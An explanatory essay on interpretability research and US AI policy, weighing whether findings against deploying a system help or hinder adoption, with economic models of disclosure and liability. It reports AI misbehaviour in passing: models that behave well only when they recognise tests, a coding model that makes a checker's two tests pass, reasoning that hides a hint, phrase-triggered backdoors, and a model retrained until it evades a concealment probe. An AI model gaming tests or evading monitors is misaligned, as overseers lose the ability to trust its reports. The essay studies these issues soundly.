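# When interpretability findings argue against deploying an AI system

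## What interpretability research is, and why governments fund it to speed adoption

Interpretability research is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce their outputs. It exists because engineers train most modern systems instead of writing them rule by rule. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody decides what any one weight is for, so a system can be right nearly every time without anyone knowing why. The trained system is usually a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to one another. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are neural networks trained on text.

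Governments and companies fund interpretability research partly because they expect people to use AI sooner, and for more serious work, once somebody can explain it. This expectation is called the adoption rationale. But an explanation can also be a reason to keep a system out of use. Researchers may discover that it reaches good answers through unsound reasoning, behaves well only when tested, or has a flaw that nobody can fix. An adverse finding is any interpretability result that counts against deploying a system as it stands. People disagree about how to respond to adverse findings, partly because they disagree about what interpretability methods can show.

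### The methods, and what bad news looks like in each

The simplest way to know how a model works is to build one that a person can read. A bank might score loan applicants with a table that adds points for income, subtracts points for each missed payment, and sets a pass mark. Anyone can add up the points and see how each input changed the total, which makes the table an inherently interpretable model. Someone who knows lending can spot a problem when a line in the table makes no sense, such as one that gives applicants extra points for missed payments. Perhaps the bank's staff used to chase those customers hardest and so got the money back. The pattern in the records would be real, but a lender who relied on it after dismissing the staff would lose a lot of money. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that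 will not hold in use.

Most neural networks are far too large to read in this way, so researchers apply a separate method to the finished model to produce a post-hoc explanation. For a network that sorts photographs of welds into sound and cracked, one common technique estimates how much each part of a photograph affected the classification and shows the result as a heat map. The heat should lie over the crack. If it lies over the chalk mark that inspectors leave on welds they have already rejected, the network has learned to look for chalk, and it will pass cracked welds on a production line where no inspector has marked them yet. Another technique, the influence function, traces an output back to the training examples that affected it most. Koh and Liang used it in 2017 to find mislabelled examples, according to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026),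 which argues that the field should judge its work by the decisions it makes possible.

A post-hoc explanation is itself a kind of model of the system it explains, and it can be wrong. Orgad and colleagues warn that explanations that shift with the random seed or a slight change to the input undermine trust. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose 2019 paper they cite, wanted researchers to abandon post-hoc explanations and build inherently interpretable models instead. The US military's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), warns in its research agenda, *AI Forge* (2026), that software that writes explanations at scale may produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people then trust too much. A wrong explanation can also make a sound model look bad.

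A probe is a small classifier that researchers train only on a network's internal activity, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the network runs. To learn whether a language model distinguishes true statements from false ones, they feed it a few thousand of both, record the activity at some layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe works on new statements, the activity contains information that separates true from false. Researchers can also search for internal features without choosing a concept in advance. An algorithm splits the activity into thousands of recurring patterns, and researchers read the texts on which each pattern is strongest and give it a name, such as "French" or "concealment". An adverse finding from this method might be that a concealment feature is strongly active while the model writes a report that everything passed.

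But a common problem with probes is that they can find information in a model's activity that plays no part in its answer. A medical model's activity may reflect a patient's race only because the notes mention it. To find out whether the model relies on race, researchers can use activation patching. They run the model on two records that differ only in the patient's race, copy activity from one run into the other, and see whether the diagnosis changes. As an example, Orgad and colleagues say that patching may reveal that clinical models rely too heavily on demographic information. All these methods require white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal activity. Outsiders have this access to models whose developers publish the weights, but seldom to the most powerful commercial models, even though fear of those models motivates much of the research.

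Researchers use steering to test whether a pattern has been matched to the right concept. While the model runs, they replace *h*, the list of numbers at a layer, with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the pattern. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. For example, strengthening a feature for formality should make a friendly email stiff. If nothing changes, or if the facts in the email change too, then the label was wrong or the feature does more than its label suggests. Orgad and colleagues want the test to show both that the predicted change occurs and that everything else stays the same.

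The most awkward adverse finding from steering concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. If a researcher suppresses the model's internal pattern for "this is a test" and the model begins to misbehave, then it did well on earlier tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Developers have seen this in language models. Steering has worked less well for controlling models than for checking hypotheses about them. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, showed that rewording the instructions or training the model a little further often controls it better.

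The easiest method is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer or act. A travel-booking model may write that the cheap fare involves a night in an airport, that the customer wants to be home by ten, and that it will therefore book the more expensive flight. Sometimes the text reveals a problem directly, as when a coding model writes that the checker runs only two tests and that it will make those two pass. At other times the problem is an omission, as when researchers put a hint in a question and the model's answer follows the hint, but its written reasoning never mentions it. Such an omission undermines confidence in the method as well as the model, because it means that an innocent-looking chain of thought proves rather little.

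Finding no sign of a dangerous mechanism is weak evidence of safety with the other methods too. A positive finding is informative, but a researcher who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong layer or for the wrong concept. Orgad and colleagues describe verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism as largely unsolved, even for models with public weights. Interpretability therefore currently seems better suited to raising doubts about a model than to removing them, which is a problem for anyone who funds it to build confidence.

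### Kinds of adverse finding, and the decisions open to a developer or buyer

A hidden failure mode is a condition that causes the system to fail and that ordinary testing missed. The extreme case is a backdoor, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its input. A finding of this sort amounts to a prediction that the system will fail under a particular condition, and engineers can often test it by creating that condition.

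The case against deploying a system is harder to make when it reaches the right answers by unreliable reasoning. The weld classifier that looks for chalk may score 99 per cent on the firm's own photographs. Opponents of deployment then have no failure to show and can only argue that the score will not last, while anyone who wants to ship the product can cite the 99 per cent.

Another kind of flaw is one that nobody knows how to repair. The firm removes the chalk marks from its photographs and retrains the network, which then relies on the camera angle, because inspectors stood closer to the bad welds. Whether a flaw belongs in this category depends on the current state of engineering as well as on the system, so the verdict can change. A hidden failure mode or unreliable reasoning falls into this category once people have tried and failed to fix it. The adoption rationale is hardest to defend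 for these flaws, since nobody can offer the usual reassurance that finding a fault leads to a better product.

When interpretability findings argue against deploying a system, a developer or buyer can deploy it anyway and accept the risk. They can restrict it to certain customers or tasks, or to cases where a person checks every output. They can also delay deployment, repair the system and test it again, or withdraw it if it is already in use. Companies also use models internally, for instance to write code, so a system that is not released to the public may still be in use.

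Orgad and colleagues use "deployment decisions" in a narrower sense, for choices such as whether to return a model's answer or pass the question to another method. They list people who might act on interpretability: developers curating data, engineers debugging, clinicians validating a model's reasoning, users overriding an output and auditors enforcing compliance. None of these people decides against deployment, except possibly the auditors. The paper treats pausing deployment as a blunt instrument, and its authors want interpretability to make monitoring and mitigation cheaper by comparison. That is a reasonable aim, but it shows how easily researchers, as well as officials, come to think of interpretability as a way to keep systems running.

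### The passage in America's AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. A short passage headed "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" is the primary US text for the argument that funding interpretability research speeds adoption. Control here means keeping a system to what its operators intend, and robustness means withstanding deliberate attack.

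The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), in AGORA's archive copy, argues that technologists understand language models in general but often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes any particular system hard to predict. It says this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and in other work "where lives are at stake", and that breakthroughs on these problems would let the country use AI more fully in high-stakes national security work. The administration thus treats opacity as a problem because it limits the use of AI, and does not discuss harm from systems already in use.

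Three recommendations follow:

- DARPA is to lead a technology development programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, and with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models.
- The government is to give the three subjects priority in its forthcoming National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan.
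- The departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, together with CAISI, NSF and academic partners, are to coordinate a hackathon in which outside talent tests AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, use control and security vulnerabilities.

The hackathon is the item most likely to produce adverse findings about particular systems, because its purpose is to find weaknesses.

The passage is in the first of the plan's three pillars, "Accelerate AI Innovation". The White House's web page for *America's AI Action Plan* lists it between a heading on the science of AI and one on evaluations, followed by "Accelerate AI Adoption in Government". The administration could have put interpretability in a more cautionary place, the third pillar, on diplomacy and security, which has a heading on national security risks in frontier models, the most capable ones. The word "adoption" doesn't appear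 in the passage, but it appears often in the neighbouring ones. Under "Enable AI Adoption", in AGORA's copy, the administration blames slow uptake partly on "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology" and calls for a "try-first" culture in American industry. On this view, funding research that improves understanding of AI is a way to speed its adoption.

In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had already urged federal agencies to fund high-risk research on robustness, reliability and interpretability for national security. After the AI Action Plan was published, the Federation of American Scientists, in *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), welcomed its support for interpretability research and called interpretability essential to public trust. The Federation also wanted agencies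 to prefer interpretable AI when they buy systems for high-stakes work, and to have companies and research organisations probe critical systems for faults. These proposals fit less comfortably with a try-first culture, because they would sometimes give a purchasing officer grounds to reject a system.

European law gives an official reason besides adoption to care about interpretability, which is to protect the people whom a decision affects. Orgad and colleagues cite the explanation requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, and the limits that its data protection regulation places on automated decisions with significant effects. A duty to explain a decision applies even if the explanation doesn't make people more willing to use the system.

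### What became of the programme

The Federation of American Scientists warned in 2025 that the plan would stay "aspirational" without money, staff and deadlines. Interpretability research later received some of that support. In September 2025 the White House budget and science directors sent agency heads a memo on research priorities, which included interpretability, according to *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (Axios, 2025). On 1 June 2026 DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, a joint programme in collaboration with CAISI. In the announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA justified the public effort by saying that private industry neglects problems with no immediate commercial use. A Department of War release, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, listed the programme with a figure of $40 million.

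On its *AI Forge* programme page, DARPA states the adoption rationale more directly than the Action Plan did. It hypothesises that research of this kind "can accelerate the adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies", but offers no evidence for this on that page.

DARPA drew up its research agenda after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. Five of the agenda's fifteen challenges are on interpretability. The first is to develop causal methods that let an operator predict how a model will behave under stress, since many current methods show only that some feature mattered. The second is to trace failures that emerge after a long run of interactions, without access to the model's internals. The third is to produce automated explanations that are continuously checked for truth.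 The fourth concerns agents, which are systems that plan and use tools over many steps, and the fifth is how to evaluate scientific results that surpass human expertise. Success at any of these would produce many adverse findings.

Universities compete for the work through a forum. GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's website, says on its page *About AI Forge* that winning teams get twelve months and that the first cycle capped each budget at $1.5 million. The sponsors include the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command, which are also likely customers for the systems under study. In late August 2026, the page showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The first cycle then closed to applicants. By late 2026, the forum's home page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, listed a second set of nine challenges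 and had added a fourth heading, AI assurance. It also used CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The administration had already collected public comments for the strategic plan, the second of the recommendations, in the spring of 2025. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, recorded them in *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). The Wilson Center judged in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) that a majority of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations had made progress by 27 August 2026.

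It is unclear how DARPA expects anyone to treat an adverse finding. The agency's stated goal is for decision-makers to deploy advanced AI with "justified confidence", which could imply that they should not deploy a system when the evidence does not justify confidence. DARPA also wants evidence that certification officials can use, and controls that can pause a misbehaving agent in operation. But in the part of the agenda on robustness, DARPA takes the position, before the research is done, that the benefits of systems that keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, and it sets researchers to solve the resulting "profound security vulnerabilities". According to GovSignals, the second cycle's question on interpretability is whether researchers can detect emerging failures early enough to act, and establish their causes "and how to correct them", with no outcome mentioned other than correction.

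The Action Plan's passage gives the officials who authorise military systems no instructions for what to do when interpretability research finds a reason not to deploy one. A research agenda need not contain procurement rules, and these officials have their own procedures. But a team funded by AI Forge might show that a targeting aid gets its right answers from an irrelevant cue, such as a chalk mark, and that nobody can train it to stop. The passage does not specify who must be told or whether anyone must then keep the system out of the field.

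## The view that findings against a system serve adoption

Some supporters of the adoption rationale see no conflict between it and adverse findings. They would keep the targeting aid out of the field and would expect this to help the armed forces adopt AI, because commanders have no reason to trust systems that pass an inspection unless bad systems fail it. The argument combines points from policy proposals, an essay by the head of an AI company and a research paper.

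### How stopping one system could help the others

If a testing office approves every system developers submit, a hospital learns nothing from its approval. Orgad and colleagues judge interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. By that standard, an inspection that could never change what anyone does with a system is useless, no matter how much researchers learn from it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* (2025), shares DARPA's goal of "justified confidence", which automatic approval could not provide.

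In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, compares the ideal inspection to a medical scan. Anthropic's long-run aim is a scan that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. Training may reward a model for seeming well behaved, so Amodei wants developers to keep the scan as a check that training has not influenced. He advises them to be very hesitant to train a model on the scan's results, and not to consult it too often while they revise the same model, because each revision makes passing the scan slightly less informative. These precautions would be pointless if the developer meant to release the model whatever the scan showed.

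Supporters of this view expect the rejection of a bad system to help the others. A hospital that has bought a faulty diagnostic model may well refuse the next one, even if the next one is sound. The National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan US body, predicted in 2021 that if AI systems were often faulty or unpredictable, "Congress will not fund them, and the American people will not support them". The Federation of American Scientists quotes this prediction in its memo. In *Securing American AI Leadership* (2025), its response to a White House request for comments, the Federation warned that accidents could erode trust and stall progress, and it proposed a national hub where companies could report AI incidents in confidence. After the Action Plan appeared, the Federation argued that a failure to address bias would also hold back beneficial adoption. Americans for Responsible Innovation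 (2025), an advocacy group, told the White House that businesses will fully embrace AI only once it reliably avoids major errors.

These are predictions about how people will react, and the Federation's memo does not measure how far distrust spreads from one system to another. News that a system was stopped might also reduce trust in the rest. Many AI products run on the same few language models, so a serious flaw in one product may be present in others, and buyers who hear about it may suspect those products too.

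Supporters also argue that people can do something about a flaw once they know of it. Amodei uses the analogy of a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. He reports an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, the experiment tested whether teams could find a flaw, and fixing one may be much harder.

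The Federation of American Scientists suggests that interpretability might help engineers correct a model's out-of-date facts, make it forget secrets it memorised in training, and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The Federation admits that current methods of editing and forgetting can damage a model's performance. It still expects engineers to respond to bad findings normally by repairing the model, using interpretability tools to patch the weaknesses found by its proposed security tests. Orgad and colleagues describe targeted repair of a trained model as not yet fully practical. But they cite a robotics case in which researchers used influence functions to find the demonstrations that were making a robot worse, and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33 per cent of the original training data.

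A company may be able to work around a flaw it can't fix. If researchers can predict from a model's internal activity which questions it will get wrong, the company can send those questions elsewhere. To show the possible benefit, Orgad and colleagues cite a system that routed questions by uncertainty. It matched the performance of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at up to 98 per cent lower cost.

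### Two meanings of adoption

Adoption can mean the number of systems people deploy, or the lasting, useful use they get from them. A ministry that installed fifty systems and abandoned forty of them within a year would do well by the first measure but badly by the second. The argument that findings against a system serve adoption usually needs the second meaning.

Suppose that a sound system is worth +10 to society, a flawed one is worth −40, and 15 per cent of systems are flawed. If people deploy every system without inspecting it, the average value is

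0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5.

Now suppose that an inspection catches 60 per cent of the flawed systems but also flags 10 per cent of the sound ones by mistake. Nobody deploys a flagged system, so each of those is worth zero. The average becomes

(0.85 × 0.9 × 10) − (0.15 × 0.4 × 40) = 7.65 − 2.4 = 5.25.

Inspection more than doubles the value and is worthwhile if it costs less than 2.75 per system. The table gives the results for 1,000 systems. Its final row shows an optimistic case, in which engineers repair every flawed system that the inspection caught and a second look clears every sound system that it flagged.

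| Policy | Systems in use | Sound | Flawed | Average value per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy everything without inspection | 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 2.5 |
| Inspect and hold back whatever is flagged | 825 | 765 | 60 | 5.25 |
| Inspect, then repair or clear whatever is flagged | 1,000 | 940 | 60 | 7.0 |

Holding back the 175 flagged systems reduces the number in use from 1,000 to 825. It keeps 90 flawed systems out of use, but also 85 sound ones, so an official whose job is to count deployments would see only a loss. Although nearly half of the flagged systems are sound, releasing all of them would bring 850 in benefits and 3,600 in harm.

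The figures don't include any effect on trust. Inspection prevents 90 failures but keeps 85 sound systems out of use. An official who ignored the harm itself and cared only about how many sound systems stay in use should therefore favour inspection only if each failure would drive about one sound system out of use. That seems plausible for a widely reported hospital accident, but much less so for a bad film recommendation.

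Inspection can also increase the number of deployments if buyers would otherwise refuse every system. With these payoffs, deploying without inspection does more harm than good once more than 20 per cent of systems are flawed. If 25 per cent were flawed, a careful buyer who could not inspect the systems would take none of them. With the same inspection as before, the buyer could take the 775 systems that passed, and the average value over all 1,000 would be 2.75.

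Amodei argues that companies don't use AI in many high-stakes financial or safety-critical settings because they cannot fully set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. In mortgage lending, the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, which rules out a model that nobody can explain. The case for welcoming adverse findings is strongest in these settings, because buyers who cannot tell good systems from bad ones won't use either.

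Some evidence suggests that transparency helps in practice. Orgad and colleagues cite a tool that combined GPT-4 with a rule-based system to extract data from clinical records, and they credit its transparency with enabling radiologists to use it confidently. However, they cite other research suggesting that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance, so confident radiologists are not necessarily making better decisions.

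The example also depends on the inspection's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged more than about 42 per cent of the sound systems, society would do better without it. Amodei expected interpretability to diagnose problems in advanced models reliably within five to ten years of his essay, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Until the methods are that good, supporters are partly defending an inspection that does not exist yet.

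### Who would act on a flag

The calculations treat society as a single decision-maker that bears all the harm and always acts on the inspection. If somebody inspects every system but releases the flagged ones anyway, the average value falls back to 2.5, minus the cost of inspecting. A developer may be tempted to do this because it loses the sale if it holds a system back, while much of the harm from a flawed system falls on other people.

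The supporters themselves describe strong pressure to deploy. The Federation of American Scientists warns that policymakers may soon have to choose between deploying extremely powerful systems that nobody understands and slowing down and falling behind, and it wants faster research so that they can avoid this choice. Amodei suggests that export controls on chips could give the United States a lead of a year or two over China, and that it could use part of this lead to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. But in a footnote he doubts that any slowdown to address risk is possible, even among companies in democratic countries, because AI is so valuable and market pressure is so strong.

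Amodei thinks that a slowdown would be barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. This is a reason to fund the research, but it is in some tension with the claim that adverse findings serve adoption. A finding that persuaded companies to slow down would count against advanced AI in general, and buyers might have no better system to choose.

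Supporters can reply that buyers, insurers and courts will make developers act on a flag. The Federation of American Scientists wants federal agencies to count a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost when they compare bids. For example, an agency choosing between an opaque system at $10 million and an interpretable one at $11 million might add $2 million to the opaque system's price for the risk of hidden faults. The agency would need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which the Federation concedes is currently difficult. In its response to the White House, the Federation therefore proposes a national initiative on explainability to develop standard measures and shared test problems, citing the Human Genome Project as a precedent. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, wants a stricter rule for national security, under which only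 models that met standards of reliability and governability would be deployed.

Private customers may want explanations too. Amodei said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that highly value explanations of decisions, and he told competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability themselves.

Courts can make a company pay for harm after it happens. Orgad and colleagues note that legal liability and the demands of clinical training already create high barriers to AI in medicine, even for systems that outperform people. Liability is evidently a strong pressure, but here it keeps out good systems as well as bad ones. An inspection would help the good ones if a doctor could rely on it in court. An insurer that covers a hospital against wrong diagnoses would also have reason to ask for the results, and could charge more for a system with an unresolved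 flag or refuse to cover it. If the premium matched the expected harm, the hospital would have to consider that harm when deciding whether to use the system.

Findings against a system can serve adoption only if buyers, insurers and courts learn of them. The developer often has the only white-box access and may lose customers by publicising a flaw. In his 2025 essay, Amodei supported a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought it was too early to make the tests themselves compulsory, because it was unclear what a law should require. A company might comply with such a disclosure law by describing its methods without publishing every bad result.

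Outsiders and employees could fill some of the gap. The Federation of American Scientists proposed legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith, which more than 350 researchers had requested in a 2024 open letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted protection for employees who report dangerous activities at AI companies, even when those activities are not clearly illegal. But researchers without white-box access will miss flaws that show up only in a model's internal activity.

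Amodei has since decided that disclosure is not enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he calls for mandatory third-party testing of models above a computing threshold, and for the government to have the power to block or reverse their release. He bases the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and can ground them. The comparison fits the adoption argument, since people board aircraft partly because a regulator can ground unsafe ones. But the power he proposes would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. It would not cover a weld classifier that relies on chalk marks, so any pressure to withdraw the classifier would still have to come from the factory's customers, its insurer or a court.

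## The view that a duty to promote adoption weakens findings against a system

A company that sells weld classifiers is a poor judge of whether to withdraw one, and critics of the adoption rationale doubt that a government eager for people to use AI would judge much better. Some public bodies have an official duty to promote the use of AI (a pro-adoption mandate) and may also have to judge particular systems. Critics expect such a body to see an adverse finding as an obstacle to its work. The adoption rationale would then defeat itself, because its supporters tell buyers that inspection will stop bad systems, but the people responsible for stopping them get credit for putting systems into use.

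An adverse finding can disappear at four points. In the case of the targeting aid that relies on an irrelevant cue, the programme office may never pay for a study of how the aid works, so nobody finds the cue. An engineer may discover the cue but leave it out of her report to the customer. If she does report it, the officer who approves the aid may sign anyway. Or the developer may retrain the aid until the test no longer detects the cue, although the aid still relies on it.

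The losses compound. If an unfavourable finding had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each of the four points, independently of the others, only 41 per cent of such findings would change a decision. Favourable results face fewer obstacles because people are glad to pass them on. Buyers would therefore see mostly good news and might trust the systems too much.

### A deployer that bears a fifth of the harm

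None of this requires dishonesty. In the earlier example, 15 per cent of systems are flawed, and an inspection catches 60 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of the sound ones. The deployer still gets the full benefit of 10 from a sound system, but it now bears only a fifth of the harm of 40 from a flawed one, which is 8.

A company can easily end up in this position. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) points out that victims may not sue and that the company may be unable to pay in full. If two victims in five sued and each recovered half of their loss, the company would pay a fifth of the total loss.

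Deploying every system without inspection is worth, on average,

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 8 = 7.3

to the deployer. Holding back the flagged systems is worth

(0.85 × 0.9 × 10) − (0.15 × 0.4 × 8) = 7.65 − 0.48 = 7.17.

The deployer does slightly better by ignoring the flags. If it releases the 175 flagged systems in every 1,000, of which 85 are sound, it gains 850 and bears 720 of the harm, while other people bear 2,880. Since it would release the flagged systems anyway, it gains nothing by checking for flags. It would act on a flag only if it bore more than about 24 per cent of the harm, because its share would then exceed the 850 it gains.

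| Share of the harm the deployer bears | Value to it of deploying everything | Value to it of holding back flagged systems | Most it would pay to inspect each system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.30 | 7.17 | 0 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 6.45 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 2.50 | 5.25 | 2.75 |

If the inspection cost 1 per system, only deployers that bore at least about 51 per cent of the harm would pay for it. Those that bore between 24 and 51 per cent would act on the results of a free inspection but would not buy one, so public money for interpretability research could do a lot of good with them. A free inspection would not change what deployers do if they bore less than 24 per cent.

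Inspection could even make matters worse if the deployer releases the systems it flags. About 7 per cent of the systems in use would be flawed if the deployer held back the flagged ones, compared with 15 per cent if it released them all. A hospital that takes "inspected" as a sign of quality would then trust the systems more than it should. Interpretability research would have increased adoption by giving the products an unearned reputation.

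### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

One remedy is to require developers to publish what they find, though economists who have modelled such requirements warn that the rules can lead companies to find out less.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, reached a result that they call paradoxical: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". In their model testing is free, so when disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested its product and is hiding a bad result. A seller therefore does better to test and publish. If disclosure is mandatory and sellers obey the law, a silent seller can't have tested, so buyers have no reason to suspect it and will pay the price of an average product.

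Interpretability work costs money, which makes a developer's silence less suspicious. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) models an intermediary that charges the owner of an asset for a test. In one of the possible outcomes, nobody buys the test, because the market treats silence as "no news" and pays the asset's average value. The market for AI may be closer to this outcome. A hospital that doesn't expect a developer to have studied its model's internal activity won't be suspicious when the developer has no results to show.

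In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms with different testing costs. Each firm sells a different product, doesn't know how much harm customers should expect from it, and can pay to find out. Customers cannot see whether a firm has tested, but they draw sensible conclusions from its silence. In the basic model, nobody compensates customers for harm. A firm with a good result can prove it. Where disclosure is mandatory, the state can at least sometimes discover that a firm is hiding a bad result.

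In a small example of the model, the expected harm from a product is equally likely to be 0 or 4, and a firm earns (10 − *h*)² when its customers expect harm of *h*. If firms must publish their results, customers know that a silent firm hasn't tested. They expect harm of 2 from its product, and it earns 64. A firm that tests earns either 100 or 36, an average of 68. Testing is therefore worth 4, and no firm will do it if it costs 5.

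Now let publication be voluntary, and suppose that half of the firms can test for 5 while the others can't afford to test at all. A quarter of all firms learn that their product is harmless and announce it. Another quarter learn that theirs is harmful and keep quiet, and customers cannot tell them from the half that never tested. The average harm among silent firms is

(½ × 2 + ¼ × 4) ÷ ¾ ≈ 2.67,

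so a silent firm earns about 54. A firm that tests earns either 100 or 54, an average of 77, compared with 54 if it doesn't test. Testing is now worth about 23, and every firm that can afford it will do it. The freedom to bury a bad result makes bad news less costly, and it also makes ignorance more costly, because customers suspect every silent firm.

Society can be better off under either voluntary or mandatory disclosure. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and so to more favorable results that customers can rely on, but some customers buy products that the seller knows are harmful. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

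A duty to disclose therefore gives firms less reason to test when testing is voluntary, bad news would reduce their sales, and they don't have to compensate customers in full. If the government could perfectly control how much firms test, Polinsky and Shavell would make disclosure compulsory too. Actual testing rules have gaps. For example, US bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but they don't have to test how long the brake cables last. Rules for AI would have similar gaps, because a regulator can only require tests for flaws that somebody has thought of.

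Strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, can also remove the problem. Customers who know they will be compensated ignore the product's risk, so in the basic model it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. Firms in the model take just enough care to avoid paying, so the problem returns.

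Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, examined whether liability gives people enough reason to learn how dangerous their own activities are. According to *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), he assumed that people care only about their average costs and have no insurance. Under these assumptions, strict liability leads people to seek the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. The effect of a negligence rule depends on its details, such as whether it takes account of whether people investigated the risk.

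Insurance can remove a hospital's incentive to investigate an AI system. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that people may prefer not to know their risk even when information is free, assuming that they dislike risk and insurers charge fair premiums. Suppose a hospital pays 50 for insurance and precautions while nobody knows how dangerous its diagnostic model is. If it investigates, it has an equal chance of paying 20 after good news or 76 after bad news. Investigating lowers the average to 48 because the hospital can match its precautions to the danger, but a cautious hospital may still prefer to pay a certain 50. Insurers may therefore discourage hospitals from taking flags seriously unless they charge extra for systems that nobody has investigated, though some supporters of the adoption rationale expect insurance to have the opposite effect.

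These models leave out two important features of AI. A firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model can't repair its product after learning that it is harmful, whereas a developer that expects to fix a flaw has an additional reason to look for it. On the other hand, all the harm in their model falls on customers, who buy less when they hear bad news about the product. The people who drive over a badly welded bridge never bought the weld classifier, so the developer loses no sales by endangering them. The developer would have enough reason to look for flaws only if strict liability protected these people as well as the customers.

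### Findings that people hide, ignore or train away

Even when someone examines a system, the findings may stay inside the organisation. In Brookings' *Explainability won’t save AI*, Jessica Newman describes a 2020 study of twenty organisations that used methods for explaining AI systems. Most used the explanations internally, chiefly to help engineers check their models and spot spurious correlations. Newman concludes that engineers who find a model's flaws may lack incentives to tell people outside. The study predates today's large language models, but those incentives have not obviously changed. Participants in a laboratory experiment also passed on good news and withheld bad, according to an abstract in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*.

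Heavier penalties for hiding results may not help. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages if he is caught withholding his estimate of an asset's value from buyers. The seller discloses less often when either the damages or the chance of being caught increases. A likely reason is that buyers will pay more for an asset they know little about if they can claim damages later.

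Even a finding that reaches the person in charge may have no effect. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that pressure to move faster reduces scrutiny, and that documents written by AI may look coherent when no person understands them. They say a safety argument has "pathological coherence" if it is coherent only because things were left out, for example by omitting awkward facts, playing down the views of dissenting experts, or drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly. A safety argument for the weld classifier might cover only the firm's own photographs, which include the chalk marks. Every statement in it could be true even though the classifier would fail on a new production line.

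To counter this, Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to list what they don't understand and mark the items the decision depends on. They would then have to resolve each marked item, justify relying on someone else's understanding of it, or treat it as a reason not to decide. An officer could still approve the targeting aid, but she would find it harder to claim afterwards that she hadn't noticed the problem. The researchers tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of a book about extreme AI risk. They did not try their proposed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, so it is unclear how well the method would work under a deadline.

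The remaining danger is that developers adjust a system until it passes. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that the race to release models discourages thorough evaluation, and that companies can engineer their products to do well on benchmarks. They cite a 1990s dispute between Pendragon and Sun Microsystems over the CaffeineMark benchmark, and the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which software reduced cars' emissions when it recognised a test.

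An AI developer could produce a similar result by accident if it ignored Amodei's warning and retrained a language model until a probe stopped detecting concealment. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the model had stopped concealing things or was merely evading the probe. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have white-box access, third-party auditors have partial access, and independent researchers can only try inputs and observe outputs.

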